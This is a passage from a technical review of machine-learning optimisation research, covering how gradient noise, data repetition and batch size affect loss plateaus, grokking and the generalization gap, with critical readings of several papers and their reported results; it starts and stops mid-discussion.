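Since ζ² is proportional to η/B, a high enough learning rate or a small enough batch makes this quantity negative. The saddle then attracts the weights, even though the loss falls as they move away from it. Shallow saddles, where μ is small, start attracting the weights at the lowest noise levels. In trained networks, Chen and colleagues found units that had shrunk to zero or become copies of each other. They regard this mainly as a benefit, because a simpler network can do better on new data.

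*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) limits how widely this applies. It reports that SGD converges to such simple saddles only if the noise is strong enough and the learning rate is large, but not too large.

Noise also fades near the saddles of deep linear networks. Corlouer and colleagues calculated how strongly it affects each component of the target. In a four-layer network, if w is the learned strength of a component and s is its full strength, the variance of the noise is proportional to

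(η/B) × (s − w)² × w³

Gradient noise is strongest when the network has learned 60 percent of a component. At 1 percent, the noise variance is about 35,000 times smaller, so noise moves the network very little on the plateau. In experiments with a six-layer network, SGD took longer than gradient descent to learn the components.

### Noise that makes two units alike

Noise can also create the symmetry that causes a plateau. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, showed this with two tanh units that share a single input x. The target was 2 tanh(x) − tanh(4x), so the units had to differ to fit it. Training used one random example per step and a learning rate of 0.1.

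The units' incoming weights become similar first. Let r be half the difference between the incoming weights and s half the difference between the outgoing weights. When r is small, each step multiplies s by about

1 − η × c × r²x²

where c is positive, and adds a small term that can have either sign. With the exact average gradient, r shrinks steadily to zero, so s stops shrinking and the outgoing weights can stay different. With random examples, r keeps fluctuating around zero. Its square is then positive on average, so s continues to shrink and the two units become nearly identical. Sato and colleagues call this noise-induced synchronisation, by analogy with oscillators that fall into step when the same random signal drives them.

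When the inputs had a variance of 1, the incoming weights were close together by step 10,000 and the outgoing weights by step 30,000. About 20 percent of the runs were still near this state at step 100,000. The average escape time was shortest at an input variance of about 0.07 and longer at both 0.004 and 0.15.

Sato and colleagues conclude that an intermediate amount of noise is best. However, they varied the noise by changing the input variance, which also changes the average gradient. Yoshida and Okada's equations show that small inputs lengthen plateaus even without noise, so the long waits at low variance may have nothing to do with noise. The longer waits at high variance are better evidence of an effect of noise, because the calculation for s explains them. Changing the batch size while keeping the same inputs would be a cleaner test.

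### A lookup task where noise seems to delay escape

Mihir Sahasrabudhe's *Marginals Before Conditionals* tests how noise affects a transformer. Each input contains a six-character string with K possible answers and a two-character selector that determines which one is correct. A network that learns the possible answers but ignores the selector cannot get its loss below ln K, which is about 3.0 when K = 20.

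Sahasrabudhe used AdamW to train the main network, which had four layers and about 600,000 parameters. Its loss fell to almost exactly ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to thousands of steps, and then dropped nearly to zero. The plateau is a partial solution in which the network has narrowed the answer to K candidates.

The plateau's length depended on the number of examples in the data set. With 10,000 examples, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps. The network also learned to use the selector for all the strings at around the same time. Halfway through the plateau, it had not reached 80 percent accuracy on any of the 200 strings tested.

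Sahasrabudhe then varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate of 0.001, with K = 20 and 20,000 examples. The wait ends when the loss first falls below half of ln K:

| Batch size | Steps to escape | Examples to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

The last column is labeled "tokens" in the paper, but it counts examples, because it is the number of steps times the batch size. The smallest batch needed 1.8 times as many examples as the batches of 128 and 256, and Sahasrabudhe interprets this as a delay caused by noise.

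The 1.8-fold difference is weak evidence. Each row comes from a single run, and when Sahasrabudhe repeated other settings with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was 22 to 71 percent of its mean. Other parts of the paper give waits of 3,950 and about 8,700 steps for what appear to be the same settings as the 3,200-step run. The number of examples also rises again at a batch size of 512, where noise is lowest. The warm-up may explain some of that rise, because the learning rate was still increasing for the first 500 of that run's 1,000 steps.

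The steps column is more informative about barriers. If the network had to climb one, larger batches would need more steps because their gradients are less noisy. Instead, the number of steps fell by a factor of 23, which is far too large to be explained by differences between seeds.

Raising the learning rate also lengthened the wait. At a batch size of 128, the network escaped after 2,100 steps with a learning rate of 0.0003 and after 7,550 steps with 0.002. If the higher rate had only sped up training, the wait would have been almost seven times shorter. These were single runs too, but some of the repeated experiments showed the same effect. With K = 20 and three seeds per setting, the average wait rose from 5,750 steps at a rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003, an increase well beyond the variation between seeds.

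The increase was not steady on easier versions of the task. With K = 10, the averages were 5,950, 9,867 and 8,533 steps at learning rates of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007. A high learning rate can make training overshoot even without noise, so these results do not show that noise caused the delay. Repeating the comparison with the full data set at every step would help separate the two effects. In Aquino-Michaels's recall task, escape was also slower when there was more noise at a fixed learning rate.

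Sahasrabudhe also added random errors to the training answers. With 20 percent of the answers wrong, the network needed 16 times as many examples. This is a poor test of gradient noise because wrong answers also make the task harder, as Sahasrabudhe acknowledges.

### What the curvature measurements show

Sahasrabudhe measured the highest and lowest curvature of the loss across directions. During the K = 20 plateau, they were typically about 2.8 and −0.005. The negative value means the loss curved downward in at least one direction, so the network was near a saddle rather than in a local minimum. After the escape, the lowest curvature was slightly positive.

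The proposed explanation is that noise mostly shakes the weights in the steep directions, which makes it harder for them to line up with the shallow downhill direction. Sahasrabudhe calls this an entropic force. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) develops a theory of such forces, which arise from random batches and finite steps. In this theory, the forces preserve discrete symmetries, such as the ability to swap two hidden units.

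However, Sahasrabudhe did not measure the direction of the noise, and the curvature alone doesn't explain the timing. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, movement along a direction with curvature −0.005 would take 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e. The network escaped after 3,200 steps, so either AdamW's rescaling of the steps matters a great deal or the measured curvature does not represent the whole plateau.

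Successive changes in the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions during the plateau, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Sahasrabudhe describes this as a random walk, but it is also compatible with slow, steady progress. The similarity would also be 0.04 if each change combined random movement with a consistent drift one-fifth as long as the change itself. After about 25 changes, the total drift would exceed the total random movement. Other measurements suggest there was progress, because the network began to respond to the selector about halfway through the plateau.

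### Escape from metastable states

The main experiment on how noise can help uses a loss landscape with real barriers. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that such barriers cause grokking. They trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights on data with two features, and added L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights.

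The penalty creates the barriers. If a feature has strength s in the data and the network has learned it with strength λ, its contribution to the loss is

½(λ − s)² + 1.5 × β × λ^(2/3)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The second term rises very steeply from λ = 0, so ignoring the feature is always a local minimum. If β is low enough, there is a second minimum where the network has learned the feature, with a barrier in between. A two-layer network has no such barrier, because its penalty grows in proportion to λ.

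The network can therefore be in one of three phases, in which it has learned neither feature, only the stronger one, or both. A phase is metastable if the network can stay in it for a long time even though a better phase exists. In the experiments, the stronger feature became learnable when β fell below about 0.42, and the weaker one when β fell below about 0.36.

Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped the network by first training it with β = 0.361, just too high for the weaker feature, and then lowering β to 0.32. The network stayed in the one-feature phase for about 5,500 epochs, or 44,000 steps, before it abruptly learned the second feature. When they started it with neither feature, it took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both. It took about 10 epochs when they started from ordinary random weights, so the barriers delayed only the networks that started behind them.

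One experiment tested the role of noise by measuring the escape time from the one-feature phase at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 seeds each. The logarithm of the average escape time rose almost linearly with B/η, the ratio of batch size to learning rate, as the Arrhenius law predicts. A linear fit explained 99.1 percent of the variance. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment tested the claim that η/B controls escape time only by varying the learning rate.

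The fit is also less decisive than it looks. If the wait were proportional to 1/η, with no barrier, a straight line through the same five learning rates would still explain about 91 percent of the variance. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would distinguish between the two explanations much better.

Ersoy and Wiesner calculate a barrier height of about 0.003 from the shape of the loss, but 0.15 from the escape times. They attribute the difference to the network's many other directions. But in the formula they use, the correction for those directions is proportional to the noise level, so it changes the overall length of the wait and not the slope that gave them 0.15. They also estimated the noise from its total over all the weights. If this overstates the noise along the escape route, it overstates the barrier too.

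With the reported values for the weaker feature, s = 0.8 and β = 0.32, the loss formula gives a barrier of about 0.028. The loss is 0.340 when the network has learned the feature and 0.320 when it has not, so the trapped state has the lower loss. By this formula, falling back into the trapped state should be easier than escaping it. Either the loss in the experiments differed from the formula, or the escape was not a simple move to a lower minimum.

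### Does this explain grokking?

Ersoy and Wiesner also produced a curve that resembles grokking. They trained the network on only 25 examples, starting in the one-feature phase with a much weaker penalty. The training error levelled off below the test error, and after about 1,500 epochs the test error fell sharply towards it.

Treating this as noise-driven grokking has two problems. The batch size was 64, larger than the training set, so if no batch repeated an example, there was no gradient noise and something else caused the escape. The network also had not fitted its training data before the escape, as it would have in grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge that a linear network cannot memorise this data, but argue that memorisation isn't essential to the phenomenon.

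Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, had already studied similar networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. They proved that SGD can jump from a solution with more components to one with fewer, but never back. Once a component is small enough, the L2 penalty shrinks it faster than the data can make it grow, whichever examples SGD draws. Ersoy and Wiesner report jumps in the opposite direction, towards more components. The theorem requires a sufficiently small penalty and learning rate, so it may not cover their settings, but it shows that the Arrhenius law can fail for SGD even when there are real barriers.

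Evidence from networks that do memorise is still limited. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) proposes an Arrhenius law for grokking times and tests it first on arithmetic modulo 53. It analyses only the 168 of 500 runs that grokked, which can distort the estimated waiting times. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts a delay roughly proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, because weight decay takes time to shrink the weights. In its experiments, the delay grew faster than predicted as the learning rate fell. This does not rule out a barrier, which would have the same effect.

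### Telling a barrier from a saddle

The lookup and metastable-phase experiments do not contradict each other, because they concern different landscapes. Sahasrabudhe's transformer reached a saddle by itself, while Ersoy and Wiesner placed their network in a minimum that the penalty had created. The disagreement is about which landscape is typical of ordinary plateaus and of grokking, and a few measurements could help settle that for any particular network:

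| Measurement | Barrier | Saddle with noise in every direction | Saddle where noise fades away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest curvature on the plateau | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Halving the batch size at a fixed learning rate | Far fewer steps | Slightly fewer steps | More steps, or no escape |
| Continuing with the full data set at every step | No escape | Escape, slightly later | Escape, possibly sooner |

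These predictions are for plain SGD with small steps. With Adam, changing the batch size also changes the size of the useful part of each step, so noise may not be the only cause of a change in escape time. The full-data test also needs a long run, since a network at a very shallow saddle may not move visibly for a long time.

If many runs start from the same weights on the plateau and differ only in their random batches, a single high barrier should give each run a constant chance of escaping at each step. The standard deviation of their waiting times should then be about as large as the mean. The spread in Sahasrabudhe's repeated runs was smaller, which suggests there was no such barrier, but there were only three runs per setting, and they also started from different weights.

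Sahasrabudhe suggests testing the explanation for the lookup task directly by measuring how much of the gradient noise lies along the shallow downhill direction, and by adding artificial noise of equal strength in every direction. If the network is stuck because the shallow direction gets too little noise, a small amount of added noise should shorten the plateau. If the added noise lengthens the plateau, noise is holding the network back in some other way.

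## Does seeing the same data again shorten the wait?

On several artificial tasks, networks leave the plateau sooner when they train repeatedly on a limited set of examples than when every example is new. Sometimes they learn a task that they never learn from the same number of fresh examples. This is partly because a second step on an example can use its label in a way that one step cannot. Chance patterns in a small data set can also help by making some layers grow faster.

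A run that repeats its data processes more examples than its dataset contains. For example, a run that goes through 25 million different examples 24 times processes 600 million.

### What a second step on the same example adds

Consider again a single unit that has to find one hidden direction w* among d inputs. The label is y = f(w*·x), and the unit outputs g(s), where s = w·x. With the correlation loss, a step on one example adds

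η × y × g′(s) × x

to the weights. The label appears only as a multiplier, so the strength of the signal depends on how y itself correlates with the inputs. For f = z³ − 3z, whose information exponent is 3, the signal is very weak at the start.

The first step moves the weights along x. This changes s for the same example by η × y × g′(s) times the squared length of x, which is about d. If η = c/d, the change is c × y × g′(s), however large d is. A second step on that example therefore adds

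η × y × g′(s + c y g′(s)) × x ≈ η × [y g′(s) + c y² g′(s) g″(s)] × x

The new term contains the squared label and would not arise from a fresh example. Two independent inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about √d instead of d, so a step on one changes s for the other by only about c/√d. That small change also depends on the first example's label, not the second's.

Squaring the label helps because

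(z³ − 3z)² = He₆ + 9He₄ + 18He₂ + 6

The lowest degree above zero is now 2, so the effective exponent falls from 3 to 2. The pull towards w* is proportional to the overlap m instead of m², so it is about √d times stronger at a random start, ignoring constants. The number of examples needed falls from about d² to about d, up to logarithmic factors.

The next term in the expansion contains the cubed label, which includes 324z and so has exponent 1. This term therefore pulls the weights towards w* with a strength that does not depend on the overlap.

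Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, describe the first step as hidden progress. After it, the weights may be no closer to w*, but they contain a trace of each label along the corresponding input. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound for wide networks does not rule this out, because it assumes that every example is new.

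### Which targets become easier

The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce, so it is never higher than the information exponent. If f is even, meaning that f(z) = f(−z), every function of the label is even too, so the generative exponent is at least 2. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any polynomial, some power of the label lowers the information exponent to 2 if the polynomial is even and to 1 otherwise.

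Transforming the label does not help with parity. Parity labels are either +1 or −1, so every function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. For example, the square is always 1, and the cube is the label itself.

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples if each is used once | Examples if each is used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | d log d | about d log d |
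| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d, up to logarithms |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d, up to logarithms |
| z² × e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d³ |
| Sign of z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 3 | d² | no known gain |

Dandi and colleagues studied two gradient steps on the same large batch, whose size is a fixed multiple of d. They proved that these steps are enough to find every direction that correlates linearly with some polynomial of the label. In simulations with d = 5,000 and a batch of 15,000, a ReLU unit gained a clear overlap with the hidden direction of z³ − 3z after two steps on the same batch, but none when each step used a fresh batch.

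A network still cannot learn a target that is an even function in any fixed number of such steps. With an exponent of 2, the overlap grows exponentially from about 1/√d, so the wait grows with the logarithm of d. The same problem arises when the target is the sum of two identical units with different directions. The network quickly learns the sum of the two directions but not their difference, which it needs to distinguish the units. Reusing a batch a few times therefore does not remove the symmetry plateau that Saad and Solla described.

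*Repetita Iuvant* studies training on one example at a time, with two steps on each. It proves that about d examples are enough when some polynomial of the label has exponent 1, and about d × (log d)² when the lowest such exponent is 2. The result covers targets that are even polynomials, because the number of steps can grow with d. It also covers targets with several hidden directions. In simulations with the product z₁z₂z₃, training found all three directions in about d log d steps, whereas using each example once takes about d².

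The sign of z₁z₂z₃, a smooth-input version of parity, remained hard to learn. Adding z₁² − 1 to the target function made it learnable, because the network first found the direction of z₁ and could then use it to find the other two.

These results concern finding the right directions, but Lee and colleagues proved that a whole two-layer network can reach low test error. Their method needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when the target is any polynomial. When the target has a generative exponent p of 3 or more, it needs about d^(p−1) examples.

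### How far the proofs are from ordinary training

Lee and colleagues' proof uses a specialised method that draws a fresh batch after every two steps, trains the first layer before the second, and gives each hidden unit its own randomly chosen activation function. After each pair of steps, it moves the weights most of the way back towards where they were. Without this, rescaling the weights to length 1 could cancel more of the overlap than the squared or higher-power label adds.

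Their experiment was closer to normal practice. They trained 1,024 ReLU units on z³ − 3z with full-batch gradient descent, taking 16,384 steps on the same data. The network reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Online SGD with a batch size of 8 did not find the direction even after seeing on the order of d² examples.

The learning rate also has to be high enough. Tsiolis and colleagues, whose two-layer method appeared earlier, analysed repeated steps as well. If η is the learning rate of the first step on each example, the number of examples needed for z³ − 3z is, up to logarithms, the smaller of

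d² and d / (ηd)²

With 100 inputs, this gives about 100 examples at η = 0.01, 400 at 0.005 and 10,000 at 0.001. Any lower rate also gives 10,000, the same as using each example once.

Tsiolis and colleagues point out that gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a fixed data set reuses every example continually, yet the best proven bounds for it still depend on the information exponent. These bounds may be too pessimistic. Dandi and colleagues expect such training to benefit from reuse too, since many small steps can also build up a trace of each label.

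In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) object that a single pass with a different loss function can do anything two passes can. They looked for a benefit that needs many passes, using the target z², where transforming the label does not help. With the correlation loss, full-batch training still failed on far fewer than d log d examples. When they capped the square at large values in both the target and the network, full-batch training succeeded with about d examples, while a single pass still needed about d log d. The proven gain from many passes is therefore only a factor of about log d, which is roughly 7 for 1,000 inputs.

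All these proofs assume independent Gaussian inputs. Dandi and colleagues argue that the mechanism does not depend on that assumption, and that real data sets contain so many similar examples that even a single pass partly repeats itself. *Repetita Iuvant* predicts that the two steps need not be consecutive. If the other examples are nearly perpendicular to x, training on them should leave the trace of x's label mostly intact until the next epoch. Neither paper proves these extensions.

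### Repeated examples in transformers

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, tested repetition on arithmetic. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every run processed 600 million examples in batches of 64, or about 9.4 million steps, but the number of different examples varied:

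| Different examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Runs with at least 50% accuracy | Runs with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The networks with unlimited data always answered 0, which is right about 3 percent of the time. With 10 million examples or fewer, the networks overfitted and did not learn the rule. With amounts of data between these two, accuracy rose in sudden steps separated by plateaus, the last two at about 51 and 99 percent. Many of the partly successful runs therefore had only one more plateau to escape before solving the task.

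The zeros in the table are censored observations, because networks that had not succeeded when training stopped might have succeeded later. When Charton and Kempe extended the runs to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 networks with 100 million different examples reached 99 percent, so those five had only needed more training. None of the networks with unlimited data succeeded, but a modest success rate is still possible. If each of 19 such runs had a 15 percent chance of success, all of them would fail about 5 percent of the time.

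Repetition also helped networks learn to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task they can partly learn from fresh data. Charton and Kempe counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a network predicted correctly. After about a billion training examples, counting repeats, networks averaged 62 correct divisors with 25 million different examples, 37 with 100 million and 27 with unlimited data. The best amount of repetition depended on how long the networks trained. After 30 million examples, networks with only 1 or 5 million different examples were ahead, but the smallest sets later led to overfitting.

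Results on a third task, calculating the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices, were weaker. Four of 30 networks trained on limited data reached 99 percent accuracy, and none of five with unlimited data learned the task.

Repeating only some of the examples was enough. Charton and Kempe's two-set training drew a quarter of the examples from a fixed random set of 50,000, and the rest were new. On the divisor task, this raised the average score from 25 to 67 after 600 million examples. Each repeated example appeared about 3,000 times, but only once every 200,000 examples, or about 3,100 steps. Choosing the repeated examples carefully made little difference. Training failed when repeated and new examples were in separate batches.

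Unlike in grokking, generalisation was not delayed in these runs. The runs also differ from the recall experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, which repeated tokens rather than whole examples.

### Chance patterns and the growth of layers

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage on parity, single hidden directions, modular addition and a task where a transformer infers a linear rule from examples in its input. They argue that the squared-label theory cannot be the general explanation, because smaller data sets also sped up learning on parity, which has only two labels, so squaring them adds no information.

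They also used full-batch gradient descent, so every run used each of its examples once per step and had no gradient noise. On parity with 20 inputs and six relevant positions, a network trained on 16,384 random examples converged in 1,500 steps. A network trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000 steps, and because each step used 64 times as many examples, it needed at least 85 times as much computation. Neither more frequent repetition nor lower noise can explain the difference.

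Liu and colleagues attribute the speedup to the output layer. A hidden unit learns slowly until its outgoing weight has grown, as in the chain of small factors. For parity with d inputs and two relevant positions, the average signal that makes this weight grow is about 1/d. In a random sample of N examples, chance correlations between the labels and the unit's output are about 1/√N, which is larger than 1/d if N is less than d². With 100 inputs and 400 examples, the chance correlation is about 0.05 and the true signal is about 0.01. The outgoing weight then grows about five times faster, which speeds up learning in the hidden layer when training moves on to more data.

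If this is right, the labels in the small data set don't have to be correct. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks first on a small set with random labels, then on the large set with true ones. The networks learned parity about as quickly as when the first set had true labels. A phase of training on random labels also helped transformers learn modular addition. This is strong evidence that much of the benefit doesn't come from information about the task.

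Changing the layers directly also reduced the advantage of small data sets. On parity, shrinking the first layer's initial weights and enlarging those of the later layers eliminated the advantage. In transformers, the weights that determine attention mattered most. With fresh data, their best initial scale was eight times the default, which makes the initial attention scores 64 times as large. Such changes narrowed the gap on the other tasks but did not always close it.

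The supporting theorem is narrower. It covers only parity with two relevant positions, a quadratic activation function and the correlation loss, with training that moves from a small data set to all possible data. In the theorem, the advantage grows with width because wider networks start with smaller outgoing weights, but the experiments found the largest advantage in narrow networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that wide networks with standard initial weights rely less on learning features.

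Charton and Kempe used default settings and a learning rate of 0.00001, so some of their networks might have learned from fresh data if their layers had been better scaled. Nobody has tested this on their tasks. Neither the squared label nor the growth of the output layer obviously explains why repeated and new examples had to share a batch. With such a small learning rate, alternating between batches of repeated and new examples should have nearly the same average effect as mixing them.

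### Repetition in language-model fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues do not expect a similar speed-up on most web text, which already contains many near-duplicates and has less clear structure. They consider formal reasoning more promising.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that language models scored much higher after many passes through a few worked solutions than after one pass through many. The 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 averaged 39 percent on mathematics and science tests after 32 passes through 1,600 solutions, and 17 percent after one pass through 51,200. Both runs used 51,200 updates with a batch size of one. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for the single pass, so it gave repetition no advantage.

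Much of this gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. It completed 24 percent after one pass and 89 percent after 32. Counting unfinished answers as wrong, accuracy among completed answers was about 72 percent after one pass and 44 percent after 32, although the model probably completed the easier problems first. Kopiczko and colleagues did not identify a mechanism. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which fits the idea that repetition mainly taught the model how to set out and finish an answer.

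## Does training longer close the accuracy gap of large batches?

Networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data than networks trained with small ones, at least when both make the usual number of passes through the training set. This loss of test accuracy is called the generalization gap. Training for more steps closes the gap for moderately large batches, but it takes much more computation. For very large batches, more steps alone are not enough, and on some tasks a well-chosen learning rate closes the gap without extra training.

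The networks in this debate mostly perform well above chance, so closing the gap does not mean escaping a plateau like the one on parity. The debate is relevant to plateaus because the best-known study of the gap also found that a network can keep improving while its validation error is flat.

### The sharp-minima explanation

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) used Adam to train six networks on images and speech, comparing batches of 256 examples with batches of a tenth of the training set. They trained without a time limit until the loss stopped improving. The networks averaged over 98 percent accuracy on their training data at both batch sizes, but all six did worse on test data when trained with large batches. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits to 5.3 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs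 in 100 classes. Test accuracy did not peak and then fall during training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

Keskar and colleagues proposed that large batches lead to sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the highest loss within that range. For a shallow network on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes, the loss could rise by about 0.3 after small-batch training and by about 7 after large-batch training. Across the six networks, the large-batch minima were between 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch minima.

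Keskar and colleagues argue that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones, and that large batches have too little noise to do this. Flat minima should generalise better because the weights need less precision, which makes the network a simpler description of the data. They also trained with small batches first and then switched to large ones. When they switched after only a few epochs, accuracy did not improve and the minima were still sharp.

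This evidence is correlational, and sharpness can change even when the network's function doesn't. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100, the network computes the same function, but the curvature in the direction of the outgoing weight is 10,000 times as high. Keskar and colleagues also found that techniques such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, narrowed the accuracy gap even though the minima stayed relatively sharp.

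Shallue and colleagues raise two further objections. Keskar and colleagues used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, which may have suited one size better than the other. They also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output by its mean and spread over the batch, so changing the batch size probably changed the function they were training as well as the amount of gradient noise.

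### Three changes to large-batch training

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) suspected in *Train longer, generalize better* that large-batch networks were less accurate because they took fewer steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch is about 390 steps at a batch size of 128 but only 12 at 4,096. Over 100 epochs, the small-batch network takes 39,000 steps and the large-batch network about 1,200.

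They used SGD with momentum to compare a large batch of 4,096 with a small batch of 128 (256 for one network). They then made three cumulative changes to the large-batch training.

They first raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The variance of the random part of a step is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. If B is 32 times as large, η must be √32, or about 5.7, times as high to keep that variance the same. This also makes the useful part of each step 5.7 times as long, but they found that it was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random part. They also clipped the gradients, which limits their length, and this kept the higher learning rate from causing divergence in the first few steps.

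Next, they introduced ghost batch normalisation, which divides the large batch into groups of 128 and normalises each group separately, so normalisation works as it would with small batches. The gradient still averages over all 4,096 examples.

Finally, they trained the large-batch network for as many steps as the small-batch one. This made every phase of the learning rate schedule 32 times as long in epochs, or 16 times for the network whose small batch size was 256.

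The table shows the resulting accuracy on held-out data, in percent:

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost normalisation added | Equal steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.55 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
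| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.50 | 63.20 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 57.10 | 41.23 | 53.25 | 54.92 | 59.50 |

For ResNet44, a 44-layer image classifier, the large batch lowered accuracy by 6.73 points. The higher learning rate recovered 3.20 of those points and ghost normalisation another 1.20, closing about two thirds of the gap without extra epochs. Training for as many steps as the small-batch network added 2.57 points, which left the large-batch network slightly ahead.

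The large-batch runs in the AlexNet row, for the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, did not all use the same batch size. Because of memory limits, Hoffer and colleagues used a batch of 2,048 instead of 4,096 for the plain large-batch run and the run with only a higher learning rate. They also ran the last two settings with a batch of 8,192, which gave accuracies of 53.93 and 59.50 percent.

Training with large batches for as many steps as with small ones restores the accuracy but removes the advantage of large batches. In the 100-epoch example, the small-batch network processes 5 million images in 39,000 steps, while the large-batch network would process 160 million in the same number of steps. Even on hardware that handles 32 times as many images at once, the large-batch network could at best finish in the same time. In the published NIPS reviews of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017),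 one reviewer wrote that training much longer with large batches "in a sense negates their purpose".

The same reviewer asked whether equal steps would have been enough without ghost normalisation. This can't be determined from the table, because the longer runs included all three changes. Those runs also used 32 times as much computation as the small-batch runs, and the table doesn't show whether the small-batch networks would have improved with more training too.

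### Improvement behind a flat validation error

Hoffer and colleagues found that keeping the learning rate high after validation error stopped falling produced a better final network, with sharp drops in error when they later cut the rate. This worked even when training error kept falling while validation error stayed flat, which people commonly take as a sign of overfitting.

The networks in these runs were improving while the curve was flat, but the improvement appeared only after the learning rate fell and the weights fluctuated less. You can test whether a flat stretch is still useful by saving copies of the network at several points along it, lowering the learning rate from each, and comparing the final errors.

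This is good evidence that a flat validation error doesn't mean training is finished, but we can learn little from it about networks stuck at chance. Even the plain large-batch ResNet44 ended at 86 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The extra steps improved a solution the network had already found, whereas a network on the parity plateau has none to improve. The flat stretch also differs from grokking, because these networks generalised well throughout and did not first have to memorise their data.

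### Why the distance from the start might grow so slowly

Hoffer and colleagues based their argument for more steps on how far the weights move. During the phase with a high learning rate, the distance from the initial weights grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps:

distance ∝ log t

Doubling the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps. If the weights travel some distance in 1,000 steps, they need a million to travel twice as far. In an ordinary random walk, distance grows as √t, so 4,000 steps would be enough.

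To explain the logarithm, they compared training to a random walk over rough terrain. Suppose that the typical difference in loss between two points grows as d^(α/2), where d is the distance between them. To travel a distance d, the weights then have to cross barriers of about that height. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, as in the Arrhenius law, so

t ∝ exp(d^(α/2)), which gives d ∝ (log t)^(2/α)

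The measured logarithmic growth corresponds to α = 2. To check this, Hoffer and colleagues moved ResNet44's initial weights by random amounts in 1,000 random directions. The typical change in loss grew in proportion to the distance, as α = 2 requires.

Distance grew logarithmically with the number of steps at every batch size, but the slope was steepest at batch size 128. After Hoffer and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the normalisation, the slopes were much closer, so distance depended mainly on the number of steps. If the slopes were identical, 1,200 steps would take the weights about two thirds as far as 39,000 steps. Hoffer and colleagues argue informally that a flat minimum of width d is at least a distance d away, so the weights need many steps to reach one.

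The last part of the argument, that the longer runs ended in flatter minima because they had travelled further, is weak, and Hoffer and colleagues did not show it. One NIPS reviewer doubted that a slow random walk has anything to do with flat or sharp minima, and another considered the link to the theory very weak.

A logarithm can also arise with no barriers and no noise. In their discussion, Hoffer and colleagues cite a later result by Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro on logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, when a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly. The simplest version has a single weight w and the loss e^(−w), which gets closer to zero as w grows but never reaches it. Gradient descent with small steps then follows

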